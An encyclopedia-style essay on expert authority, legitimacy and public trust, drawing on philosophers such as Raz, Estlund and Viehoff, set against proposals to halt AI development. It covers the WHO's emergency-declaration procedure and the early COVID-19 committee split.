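# Expert authority and public trust in the WHO, the IPCC and proposals to halt AI

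## What expert authority, legitimacy and trust mean

Expert authority is the standing that scientists and other specialists have in decisions that affect people outside their field. Governments rely on it when they ask how a virus spreads or how fast the planet is warming, and they have set up international bodies to give the whole world one answer to some of these questions. The best known are the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

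Suppose a committee of scientists ordered the world to stop burning coal or pursuing a line of research. Whether the committee had a right to be obeyed is a separate question from whether people would obey it, because people sometimes obey bodies that have no right to command them and ignore bodies that do.

Proposals to halt the development of advanced AI have raised both questions again, because some would make scientists' judgement a condition for starting or lifting the halt. No international body has that power today, so the records of the WHO and the IPCC are among the closest evidence on how people might respond to a body that did.

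### Knowing better and having the right to decide

A surgeon tells a patient that his appendix is inflamed and has to come out. He has good reason to believe her, but she may not operate without his consent, however certain she is of the diagnosis. If he refuses, he is probably making a bad mistake, and she can tell him so as bluntly as she likes.

Epistemic authority, such as a surgeon's, gives others good reason to believe what the authority says. Practical authority is the right to issue directives that others have a duty to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), which calls epistemic authority "theoretical authority", illustrates practical authority with a speed limit. When a legislature sets the limit at 55 miles per hour, drivers have a duty to keep to it, even though nothing about the road made that exact number their duty before. Philosophers call the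 driver's reason "content-independent" because it comes from who issued the rule and how, whatever the rule's merits. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff wrote that to obey a man is to do what he tells you "because he tells you to do it".

*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) describes two cases that can be mistaken for practical authority. People have a duty not to murder whether or not the law forbids it, so their not murdering anyone is no sign of the law's authority. And someone who complies only to escape punishment is responding to the punishment. Suppose the imagined committee orders a halt to some chemical process because the fumes are lethal. Anyone who believes the finding already has a reason to stop, regardless of the order. A government that stops only because its neighbours threaten sanctions is responding to the sanctions. Practical authority is a lot to claim for the committee,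 because it requires that the order itself add a duty, and that this duty hold in at least some cases where the committee is wrong.

Authority usually has a limited scope. A manager may decide what her employees do at work, and her instructions displace their own views about what would be more efficient, but not necessarily their objection that a task is dangerous or immoral. A scientific body could likewise have authority over only one technical matter.

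Philosophers disagree about how far people are obliged to defer to experts, even in what they believe. Linda Zagzebski has argued that a layperson should let an authority's testimony replace the evidence he already has. Critics object, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties towards experts would remain if the critics are right. But even if Zagzebski is entirely right, her argument settles only what people should believe.

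People do have to obey some experts. Viehoff explains this by distinguishing two roles that expertise can play. It might be the reason for the duty to obey, or it might only be the reason for giving someone an office whose authority rests on other grounds. A central bank governor probably got the job because she understands money, but her decisions are binding because the law makes them so. If the government had appointed a less able economist by mistake, that economist's decisions would be binding instead. Whether expertise can ever create a duty to obey by itself is disputed. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy".

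### Legitimacy and public acceptance

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. It is clearer to keep "legitimacy" for the right and to call the belief "public acceptance". Buchanan and Keohane observe that when people argue about whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) is legitimate, they are arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about what anyone believes.

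Public acceptance and legitimacy can exist without each other. A government may have the firm support of most of its people while it persecutes a minority. On Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an institution that persists in violating the most basic human rights is not legitimate, however popular it is. Conversely, voters in a democracy that is waging an unjust war may think that an international body that exists to restrain such wars has no right to interfere. Buchanan and Keohane argue that this sort of opposition would hardly make the body illegitimate.

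Social scientists have mostly studied people's belief that an authority is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Max Weber traced this belief to three sources: the long existence of a political order, faith in its leaders, and trust that it follows the law. Opinion polls measure belief of this kind. Some theorists think the distinction between this belief and an actual right to power is too sharp. David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people under it. Their beliefs are then only part of the test, so a high approval rating would not be enough to show that power is legitimate.

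Buchanan and Keohane also have in mind a weaker right than the one philosophers usually discuss for states. A legitimate global body gives people a content-independent reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct others who follow them. It does not need to be fully just. If only just institutions could be legitimate, people who disagree about justice could never agree to support one, and no effective institutions would exist to make the world more just.

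Scholars disagree about whether public acceptance would lead states to obey. Buchanan and Keohane think acceptance matters a great deal, since multilateral institutions thrive only if democratic publics view them as legitimate. Realists in international relations doubt this. *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, by Tom Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a simple version of realism on which states care mainly about their power relative to other states and cooperate only superficially. If that is right, a state would defy the committee whenever obeying weakened it relative to a rival, however highly its citizens thought of the scientists.

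### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person or body, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, to trust someone is to rely on them to be competent and willing to do something, while accepting that they could let you down. Trust is well-grounded only if they really are competent and willing.

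In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of trust without trustworthiness. Clients of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran an enormous fraud, trusted him with their savings, and O'Neill says they suffered from too much trust. She concludes that more trust is a poor aim, and that the sensible aim is to trust only the trustworthy.

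Trustworthiness without trust is less well known but probably common. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached sheep farms in Cumbria, in the north of England. Farmers there had relevant knowledge, but experts from the British agriculture ministry failed to recognise it. Moore (2020) cites the episode in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* to show how official experts can define expertise too narrowly.

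A layperson deciding whether to trust an expert usually cannot check the expert's reasoning, but can look at credentials, past predictions and conflicts of interest. Moore reports that philosophers disagree about how reliable these signs are. Alvin Goldman thinks a layperson can know from a good track record that someone is an expert, while Scott Brewer, who studied juries faced with expert witnesses, is sceptical.

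Trust is also usually limited to particular tasks. As Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022) note in *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy*, epidemiologists knew more than most people about how the virus spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they had no special knowledge of what a lockdown would do to the economy or to children's welfare, or of how to weigh those losses against deaths. If a poll asks people only whether they trust a health agency, their answers do not show which of these tasks they trust it with. People can also trust an organization without accepting that it has a right to decide. Someone may believe every figure the WHO publishes and still deny that it has any right to close a border.

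### Four levels of expert power

How much right a body needs depends on what it does. Expert bodies hold power at roughly four levels.

1. **Assessing evidence.** Experts state what the research shows and how sure they are. Their report obliges no one to act.
2. **Recommending.** Experts advise a course of action, and governments remain free to refuse it. During the pandemic, Christensen and colleagues report, Norway and Denmark imposed stricter lockdowns than their epidemiologists and expert authorities had recommended, while the governments of Belgium and the Netherlands were at times unwilling to go as far as experts urged.
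3. **Making a finding that triggers legal consequences.** A body rules on a defined question, and a law or treaty attaches a consequence to the answer. The WTO's dispute procedure works this way. It first determines whether one state has broken its trade commitments to another. If so, the injured state may retaliate in ways that WTO rules would normally forbid, though it has no duty to.
4. **Issuing a binding order.** The decision itself creates the duty. A food inspector with the power to shut a kitchen is a small example. Central banks, to which many governments have handed decisions over interest rates, hold delegated power on a much larger scale.

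The IPCC produces assessment reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The WHO makes assessments and also issues recommendations. Even in a global emergency, its temporary recommendations are "non-binding advice" under the International Health Regulations, as reproduced by PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Neither body can order a state to act. In a statement carried by the Ugandan newspaper New Vision, the WHO described its role under the Regulations as one "without authority to compel action by countries".

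An expert body's formal authority is an imperfect guide to its influence. WHO recommendations are not binding, but ASIL Insights (2024), a series from the American Society of International Law, notes that they can serve as a benchmark for national health measures. A government that departs from them may have to justify doing so, and a minister with no firm view may adopt what the experts propose.

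The biggest change is from recommending to triggering. When experts recommend, politicians hear the advice before deciding. With a trigger, politicians make their decision when they write the rule, and the experts' later finding may be one those politicians would have disliked.

### What "unelected" means

Critics often call expert bodies unelected, meaning that voters did not choose their members and cannot vote them out. That is equally true of judges, central bankers and nearly every civil servant, so it cannot be the whole complaint. In a democracy, such officials normally hold powers that can be withdrawn. Moore calls this arrangement "representative expertise", in which voters authorise representatives, who delegate limited powers to experts, question them and supervise their work. Voters do not have to understand the science. They report the problems they experience, or "where the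 shoe pinches", an image Moore takes from the philosopher John Dewey, and replace representatives who fail to deal with those problems.

International bodies also have a chain of this kind, but a longer one. A voter in Denmark is five steps away from the WHO's Emergency Committee, the group of outside experts who advise on whether an outbreak is an international emergency. The voter helps elect a parliament, which keeps a government in office. The government sends delegates to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members. The Assembly appoints the WHO's Director-General, who picks the committee from a roster of specialists. The IPCC's chain is similar. Governments elect its bureau and nominate scientists, and the bureau selects the authors.

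The chain connecting voters to the WHO is weak from the start, because an election settles dozens of issues at once and hardly anyone chooses a party for its views on the WHO. It is much weaker at the World Health Assembly, where each national government is one of nearly two hundred. Even if every Danish voter agreed, they could not replace the Director-General. Many of the other governments are not accountable to voters in free elections, so their citizens lack even the first link in the chain. Buchanan and Keohane argue that undemocratic states that abuse their own citizens cannot make an international body legitimate by consenting to it, because these states have no legitimacy to pass on.

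Officials at the end of a chain of delegation also have discretion. Buchanan and Keohane accept that one can always trace a line of delegation from citizen to official, but they worry that at some point the influence of the popular will becomes "merely nominal". They raise this problem first about ordinary national bureaucracies and then about global ones, and it gets worse as the chain gets longer.

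Consent by governments restores some legitimacy. Changes to the International Health Regulations take effect automatically for every state that does not object by a deadline. Objecting is a real option, since New Vision reports that 11 of the 196 states party to the Regulations rejected the 2024 amendments. Silence can count as consent, as it does when the chair of a board meeting asks for objections and hears none. But the philosopher A. John Simmons holds that it counts only if everyone understands what silence means, dissent is easy, and its consequences are not too harmful. A health ministry can probably meet those conditions, but an individual voter has no opportunity to object. Some memberships are also hard for a government to refuse. A weak state that stays out of the WTO, for example, suffers serious economic costs.

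Defenders of the chain of delegation answer that nothing better is available. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Christiano and Sciaraffa set out the argument that states, despite their faults, respond to the people under them more than any other large institution does. Buchanan and Keohane think the conditions for global democracy, for example through a world parliament, do not exist and will not for the foreseeable future. They strongly presume that a legitimate global body needs the consent of democratic states, but they add requirements that delegation alone cannot meet. The body must not persist in serious injustice, must do more good than the feasible alternatives, and must keep to its own rules and purposes. Outsiders must also be able to challenge its goals and get them revised.

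## Whether knowing more gives experts a right to decide

The number of steps between voters and an expert body would matter much less if knowledge alone gave experts a right to decide. Plato held roughly this view. It is appealing because few people would put a life-and-death medical decision to a vote, and political decisions can also be matters of life and death.

### The argument for expert rule

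Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". He opposes it, but he sets out the case for it with some care in the chapter *Truth and Despotism*. The case has three premises, which he calls tenets:

- The Truth Tenet: some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how anyone reached the decision.
- The Knowledge Tenet: a relatively small number of people know those standards better than everyone else does.
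- The Authority Tenet: their better knowledge is a warrant for their having political authority over everyone else.

Many democrats deny the Truth Tenet, the claim that some political decisions are really better than others. If it is false, experts have nothing to be expert about. Estlund thinks that denying it has unacceptable consequences. People who campaigned for civil rights laws believed that those laws were just, and if the Truth Tenet is false, they were confused, because there was nothing for them to be right about. Elections also become hard to recommend. If their only merit is that they give everyone an equal chance of affecting the result, a coin toss has the same merit and is far cheaper. Few people would accept a coin toss, which suggests that most expect voters' judgement to be worth something.

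The Knowledge Tenet is less offensive than it looks. Nearly everyone already accepts it, because they think some people's political judgement is much worse than other people's. The tenet does not require anyone to have perfect knowledge, or the public to agree on who the wiser people are. It is also compatible with moral equality, since people can deserve equal respect while differing in how well they judge political questions.

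Estlund therefore grants both and rejects the Authority Tenet. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He calls the step from being correct to being boss the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor can point to the patient's consent, but most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so a political expert needs some other justification for having authority.

Estlund uses religion to test the step from knowledge to authority. Suppose one religion is true and has consequences for how a country should be run. If knowledge gives a right to rule, then believers in that religion have a right to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt it. Most people would reject this conclusion, probably including many of the believers. Estlund's explanation is that the doubters do not believe that the others know better. Their doubt seems to block the step from knowledge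 to authority, even though they are wrong in the example.

### What experts owe to people who doubt them

Estlund turns this explanation into a general requirement. Nobody has authority over another person without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept, where "qualified" means roughly "reasonable". If the justification had to satisfy everyone, a single Nazi could veto any government, so Estlund disqualifies the vicious and people who think their own race should rule. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope has "a pipeline to God's will", Estlund writes, it does not follow that Catholic doctrine can justify coercing atheists.

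Expert rule then fails because no candidate is so obviously wise that everyone with a qualified point of view would accept them as ruler. A committee of scientists might know best what the world should do and still lack the right to order it, because people who are neither mad nor wicked doubt that the scientists know best.

One objection is that democracy fails the same test, because reasonable people also doubt that majority rule produces good decisions. Estlund replies that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims authority. He argues that expert rule needs more justification because it permanently subjects some people to certain others, whereas a majority rules the minority only on the decision at hand, and the sides may be different next time. He thinks democracy can meet its lighter burden because every qualified point of view can recognise that it makes better decisions than chance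 would.

Estlund uses the jury as his model. A jailer may not release a prisoner merely because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. But if juries reached their verdicts at random, it would be hard to see why he should pay attention to them. In Estlund's theory, reliability therefore helps explain why a procedure binds people, but it does not give the most reliable individuals a right to take over.

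A defender of a global expert body might try to use another of Estlund's ideas. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) holds that if it would be morally wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the authority can exist as if people had consented. Perhaps it would be wrong for a government to refuse consent to a competent body in an emergency. But the defender would still face the original difficulty of showing that the body was competent, in terms that all qualified points of view could accept.

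The weak point in Estlund's argument is the word "qualified". Estlund deliberately leaves mostly open who counts as qualified, and Viehoff reports that critics doubt there is any principled way to decide. If a government that rejects mainstream climate science counts, its doubts could defeat almost any international scientific body's claim to authority. If it does not count, there may be no qualified doubt about the scientists' expertise, and Estlund's argument would no longer rule out their claim to authority.

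Estlund is writing about knowledge of what ought to be done, so his argument is strongest against orders and much weaker against findings of fact.

### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is the best-known defence of the view that people can be obliged to follow better guidance. It holds that an authority exists to serve the people under it. According to Raz's "normal justification thesis", a person normally has authority over someone who would do better at acting on the reasons he already has by following that person's directives than by using his own judgement.

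Viehoff gives an example that shows the appeal of deferring to experts. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation himself, but he can tell another passenger how. That passenger already has a duty to try to save a life when doing so requires little of her, and the best way to fulfill it is to follow the doctor's instructions because he gives them. If she weighed each instruction against her own hunches, she would lose the benefit of having a doctor there. This is why Raz thinks that an authoritative directive "pre-empts" people's own reasons, replacing them in deliberation instead of being weighed alongside them.

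This account does not require consent or elections. If governments would protect their people better by obeying a scientific committee than by relying on their own ministries, the committee would seem to have authority over them, at least on that subject. But good results that came from luck would not give it authority. In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter (2019) imagines a flight attendant who panics in an emergency and shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone out. She thinks he has no legitimate authority, because an authority must be able to identify what people have reason to do, or be ready to defer to someone who can.

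Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, replies that the benefits of obedience are "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Someone might be much better off in retirement if she followed a financial expert's instructions about her savings, and she may be foolish not to. But that gives him no right to her obedience, and if she spends the money instead, he has no standing to call her to account. Darwall thinks authority has to come from a relationship in which people are answerable to one another. An elected government can have such authority because elections let citizens hold each other, and their rulers, to account.

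In a 2010 response that Peter quotes, Raz conceded that an expert's view of what it would be good to do does not bind anyone just because an expert holds it. In his view, expertise counts when combined with something else, such as people's need to coordinate. Raz and Darwall therefore agree that expertise is not sufficient for authority, but they still disagree about whether it can be any part of the justification.

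Peter thinks it can, and she explains what is missing with the philosopher David Enoch's distinction between pointing out a reason someone already has and activating a reason that depends on some condition. A friend who mentions that today is your grandmother's birthday points out a reason you already had to call her. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing activates drivers' standing reason to stop if anyone crosses. The financial expert, like the friend, points out reasons you already have. An authority that tells everyone to drive on the left is like the pedestrian, because drivers needed to pick the same side and had no reason to favor the left until the authority named it.

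On this view, a scientific committee's directives would be most likely to bind where countries must act together. Suppose every country wants to stop some dangerous trade, but stopping achieves nothing unless they all stop on the same day. If the committee orders them to stop on a particular day, each country has a new reason to stop then. If the committee tells one country that a food additive is poisoning its own citizens, the country learns something important, but only as advice.

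Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, puts a second limit on expert authority by arguing that expertise in politics "tends to run out". Peter describes a town that is deciding whether to build a bridge, where the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer says it would be, so a vote on its stability would be redundant, and perhaps crazy. Real decisions about bridges also involve who pays and whose view is blocked, and the engineer has no special standing on those questions. Peter's own examples of issues that mix uncertain facts with moral questions include abortion, climate change and social services.

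She argues that when experts' claims are open to reasonable dispute, authority has to come from people's accountability to one another. Two people in a quarrel can appoint an arbitrator and agree to follow his ruling, although neither knows who is right. But where sound expertise is available, she holds, a government that disregards it loses legitimacy. She does not say exactly how to tell whether expertise is sound or open to reasonable dispute, and in practice much of the argument would be about that.

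### Obeying experts as a cure for one's own mistakes

Viehoff's objection to expert rule starts from the benefit that Raz describes, and it does not depend on Estlund's requirement or Darwall's. If the point of obeying an expert is to make up for one's own unreliability, obedience does not serve that purpose when people are as bad at picking the expert as they are at judging the original question.

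The condition can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that a man judges some matter correctly 60% of the time, a true expert judges it correctly 90% of the time, and impostors are always wrong. If he picks the true expert with probability q, obeying the person he picks gives him the right answer with probability 0.9q. He gains only if 0.9q is more than 0.6, so he must pick correctly more than two times in three, which means he must be better at recognising experts than at judging the matter himself. If impostors are right 30% of the time, he must still pick correctly more than half the time.

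Viehoff adds that political authority has to cover most of a community, so citizens must converge on the same expert, not just each find one worth obeying.

For many kinds of skill both conditions can be met. Someone who cannot make a shoe can tell whether it fits, and people with different ideas about medicine can still see which doctor's patients recover. Estlund gives a similar example in *Making truth safe for democracy*, an earlier essay on what he calls the problem of who will know the knowers. A mechanic who gets a car running has proved himself, because everyone agrees a car should run. Politicians can prove they know how to raise or lower taxes, but that does not prove they know which to do.

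Viehoff thinks the recognition of experts fails when it comes to moral judgement. The only way to check another person's moral track record is to compare it with one's own considered moral views, so people with different values will pick different experts, even if they all choose carefully. Political decisions need moral judgement because they are meant to be final. The doctor on the plane gives an order that binds only if there is already a duty to save the patient, whereas a government that closes schools claims that, all things considered, they ought to close.

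People might avoid the problem by obeying experts without knowing that they are experts, as small children obey their parents. Viehoff doubts that this could last in politics. If people obeyed anyone who held a certain title, and most holders happened to be wise, others would soon want the title for its own sake and acquire it without the wisdom. The public would not notice the decline because it would not know that the title was supposed to indicate wisdom.

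He leaves experts a substantial role in offices whose authority comes from something other than their expertise. Experts are not entitled to these offices, because even if great knowledge deserves a reward, the reward could be a prize or money. But there is some reason to appoint reliable people, and the public doesn't have to be able to recognise them as experts as long as those who appoint them can. This is more promising for an international body, whose authority could come from a treaty and whose members governments could choose for their competence.

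### How laypeople can tell who the experts are

Recognising scientific experts should be easier than recognising moral ones, but it can still be very hard when the scientists disagree. In September 2021 the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the British government, declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15. It pointed to a link between some of the vaccines and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks by too small a margin. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was recommending the vaccines for the same age group. A few days later the British government authorised the vaccines for that age group despite the JCVI's advice.

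Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, ask how a parent could have decided which vaccine experts to trust. Goldman suggests that laypeople compare the experts' arguments and count how many other experts agree with each side, in addition to checking familiar signs such as credentials and track records. Giubilini and colleagues doubt that any of this would have helped. A parent who could assess the statistical arguments would hardly need an expert, and credentials and track records may have been similar on both sides. Counting experts is risky because they, too, can go along with a majority for the sake of their careers, and outsiders can't easily tell how much such pressures have affected what experts say.

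They conclude that, on matters that affect the public, trust is part of what makes someone an expert, so an expert whom the public does not trust has no expert authority. They think experts can earn trust by admitting uncertainty, acknowledging disagreement and explaining the values behind their recommendations.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that a person with a better view of something has more authority about what is there, whether or not anyone believes him. Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed, was still right. If trust created authority, creationists and Darwinists whom the public trusted equally would both be authorities, although they contradict each other. There would also be nothing wrong with the public distrusting every competent scientist, since its distrust would remove their authority. Watson seems clearly right, because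 if trust and trustworthiness were the same thing, the public could never be mistaken about whom to trust.

Watson also doubts that openness reliably produces trust. When emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia became public in the "Climategate" scandal, many readers mistook ordinary scientific practice for misconduct. As Watson acknowledges, Giubilini and colleagues recommend candour in public statements, not the release of private emails, so the example is not quite fair to them. Another of his examples is harder to dismiss. British consumers estimated the safety of a genetically modified food fairly sensibly, but their confidence fell sharply when researchers told them that the government was satisfied it was safe. Greater candour may not help if people distrust the source.

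Watson advises laypeople to calibrate their trust through experts they already know in neighbouring fields. For example, someone with a friend who is a nurse can ask her what she thinks of the vaccine advice. He also points to medical teams, whose members do not check each other's qualifications before every meeting because institutions have already checked them. *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research* (Popa, 2025), the third paper in the exchange, likewise moves the question from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions. This approach seems more practical for a global panel. Hardly anyone could assess each of its scientists, but journalists, legislators and rival scientists could examine how the panel chose them and how it deals with errors.

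Watson thinks that when genuine experts are divided, everyone else should suspend judgement, and a loud group of non-experts should not break the tie. That is reasonable advice about what to believe, but a parent in 2021 could not follow it when deciding whether to vaccinate her child, because putting off the decision would leave the child unvaccinated that autumn.

### Value judgements inside expert advice

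Watson points out that the JCVI and the British government were answering different questions about the vaccine. The committee looked at medical risks and benefits, while the government also considered missed schooling and children's mental health, so some of the disagreement was not about science. He compares this to a patient whose surgeon recommends an operation for chronic pain, though having it would keep her from seeing her grandchildren for six months. The surgeon may be right about the operation, but the patient is better placed to decide whether it is worth it.

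Watson treats the dispute between the JCVI and the CDC as one about facts. Giubilini and colleagues argue that even such disputes can involve values, because anyone who makes a recommendation assumes that the evidence is good enough to act on. Two experts could read the same study in the same way and still give opposite advice. A cautious expert gives more weight to rare side effects that early data cannot rule out, while one who favours early adoption is more concerned about the people who will fall ill before researchers have collected more data.

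Both accepting a vaccine's risks and waiting for more evidence can cause harm. Between 2015 and 2017, some countries introduced a vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, although at least one group of experts had raised concerns about its risks. The harm the group foresaw occurred, and trust in vaccination in general collapsed in the affected communities. But if the vaccine had been safe, waiting would also have harmed people. Giubilini and colleagues conclude that vaccine experts have no special expertise in how to weigh these risks, which is one reason "follow the science" could never be enough to justify a policy.

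### The action threshold

A simple calculation shows how much a value judgement can change a decision even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a precaution has drawbacks of size c and completely prevents a harm of size L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Both c and L measure how bad an outcome is, on whatever common scale the decision-maker uses.

If she takes the precaution, she loses c for certain. If she does not, she loses L with probability p, so her expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than c, which is the same as

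p > c/L.

The action threshold is c/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the harm. Someone who thinks the harm would be 20 times as bad as the precaution has a threshold of 5%, while someone who thinks it would be 100 times as bad has a threshold of 1%.

Suppose the experts put the probability at 3% and everyone believes them. The table adds a third person, who agrees that the harm would be 100 but for whom the precaution is four times as burdensome.

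| Cost of precaution (c) | Size of harm (L) | Action threshold (c/L) | Expected loss at 3% | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.6 | No |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 3 | No |

None of these people has made a mistake about the science. The first two disagree about how bad the harm would be, perhaps because one cares more about people in other countries or people not yet born. The third might be the government of a poor country, for which a month without trade means hunger. Knowing more about the probability would not make them agree unless it moved the estimate above 5% or below 1%.

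A committee that estimates the risk of a harm at 3% and recommends a precaution is also assuming that the harm would be at least 33 times as bad as the precaution. That assumption may be right, but the members' scientific training gives them no special ability to know whether it is.

By the same arithmetic, disagreement among experts matters only to someone whose threshold for acting lies between their estimates. If one expert says 2% and another says 4%, a person with a threshold of 1% should act whichever expert is right, and a person with a threshold of 5% should not. Both know what to do without deciding between the experts, but someone with a threshold of 3% needs the experts to resolve their disagreement.

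Most precautions prevent only part of the harm. If this one prevented half of it, the thresholds would double, to 10% and 2%. Waiting for better evidence may also be possible, and is sometimes better than either acting or refusing to act. Some people also think a catastrophe deserves more weight than its probability multiplied by its size. They would act at a lower probability than c/L, and their disagreement with everyone else would again be about values.

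### Fixing the threshold in advance

Defenders of expert power have a good reply to all this. Governments could settle the value judgement beforehand by agreeing on the probability at which a precaution should begin. Experts would then supply only the estimate. If governments chose 1%, an estimate of 3% would trigger the precaution, and the experts would not have decided how much risk the world should bear.

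Viehoff briefly describes an arrangement of this kind, in which citizens have a democratically imposed duty to minimise the spread of infectious disease and can best do so by obeying the government's chief scientist. He accepts that the scientist may then have authority over them, but he does not count it as full political authority, because the scientist did not choose the aim. This limit makes the arrangement attractive, because citizens need to recognise only a scientific expert, which they can sometimes do, and do not have to agree on a moral one. It also answers part of Estlund's complaint, since nobody has to accept that scientists know best what the world should do.

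The arrangement works best when a problem is familiar. Engineers can set a limit for the load on a bridge because they have seen many bridges. With a new disease, governments may not know what harms to expect or what the precautions will cost, and a threshold that was sensible when they wrote it might be far too high or too low when they need it. They could require a review every few years, but an emergency may come between reviews.

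The arrangement still leaves some value judgements to the experts, who must decide which studies to count and how to combine models that disagree. Suppose that one model gives a probability of 0.5% and another gives 4%. If the trigger is 1%, the choice between them decides whether the precaution begins. Panel members will know this, and one who privately favours the precaution may find the second model more convincing than he otherwise would. Publishing the range of estimates and the reasons for choosing among them would make this bias easier to detect but would not prevent it. The problem is worst where experts' estimates differ widely, as AI scientists' estimates of catastrophic risk do.

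At the global level, governments would also have to agree on one threshold. If they chose 1%, the government in the table with a threshold of 4% would have to act on an estimate of 3%, although by its own weighing it should not. It might still accept the rule because it expects to gain from other countries' precautions in other emergencies, or because they have agreed to share its costs. Scientists can tell it how likely the harm is, but the government and the people it answers to should decide whether the bargain is worth making.

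## How the WHO declares a global emergency

The International Health Regulations, the legally binding rules on the spread of disease across borders, define a "public health emergency of international concern", or PHEIC. Governments wrote the definition and left the WHO's Director-General to decide when an outbreak meets it. A declaration adds very little to what states must do.

### From a local outbreak to a declaration

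The current rules are in the amended text that accompanied the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The procedure normally starts with a government, which must assess unusual outbreaks on its territory against four conditions: a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two apply, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.

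A government may prefer not to report an outbreak, because the news can reduce tourism and exports. The WHO can therefore use other sources, including press reports, and ask the government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it refuses the WHO's help in assessing the outbreak and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other states what it knows.

If the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way, he consults the government concerned and seeks the views of the Emergency Committee. He picks the committee's members from a roster on which every state can have one person, and they should include at least one expert nominated by a country where the outbreak is happening. That country's government may put its case to the committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting and has no veto.

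The Regulations are not entirely clear about whether the committee must meet before the declaration. One paragraph lists the committee's advice among the factors the Director-General must consider. Under another, if he and the affected government already agree that there is an emergency, he asks the committee what measures to recommend, which suggests that he does not need its opinion on whether the emergency exists. On either reading the committee only advises, since the Regulations state that the "Director-General shall make the final determination on these matters."

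The WHO Director-General has to apply a loose definition. A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an "extraordinary event" that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and could "potentially require a coordinated international response". The definition doesn't specify a number of cases or a probability. Two experts who agree about everything that has happened so far can disagree about whether it is extraordinary, and the word "potentially" can apply to a wide range of events.

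After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. These recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice", lapse after three months unless he extends them. The list of possible recommendations is long, and some sound severe, such as advising states to quarantine people, require vaccination or refuse entry to travellers. A reader who hadn't seen the definition could easily mistake the list for a list of powers.

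States may also do more than the WHO recommends, but the Regulations then impose duties on them. A state that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must tell the WHO within 48 hours and explain its reasons, unless the WHO has recommended the measure. The state should also choose the least restrictive measure that would give it the protection it wants. The WHO may ask the state to reconsider, but cannot make it reopen the border. So the binding rules on emergency measures mostly discourage governments from doing too much.

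### COVID-19: a split committee and a lost month

On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan. *COVID-19* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response to the pandemic at the request of the World Health Assembly, reconstructs the next three months. Health officials in Taiwan wrote to the WHO to ask about press reports, a disease-monitoring website carried one of the same reports, and the WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan health authorities. None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government. The WHO asked China for verification on 3 January and alerted all governments on 5 January. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was passing from person to person.

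The Emergency Committee met on 22 January and split. It advised that the outbreak was not a PHEIC, although all the members agreed that it was urgent. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that more information was needed, as Healio's *WHO delays decision on declaring an emergency over Wuhan coronavirus* (2020) reported, and he called the committee back the next day. By then China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and had begun to shut down public transport in Wuhan, but the committee reached the same conclusion. According to the WHO's account of the meeting (2020), several members thought it too early to declare a PHEIC, "given its restrictive and binary nature". They wanted an intermediate level of alert, which the Regulations did not provide.

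The disagreement was partly about evidence, because nobody yet knew how easily the virus spread. An early estimate was that each case infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. But the complaint that the alarm is all-or-nothing is about the consequences of raising it. The members who held back seem to have worried about raising a full alarm too soon, and epidemiology cannot determine how bad a false alarm would be compared with a late one.

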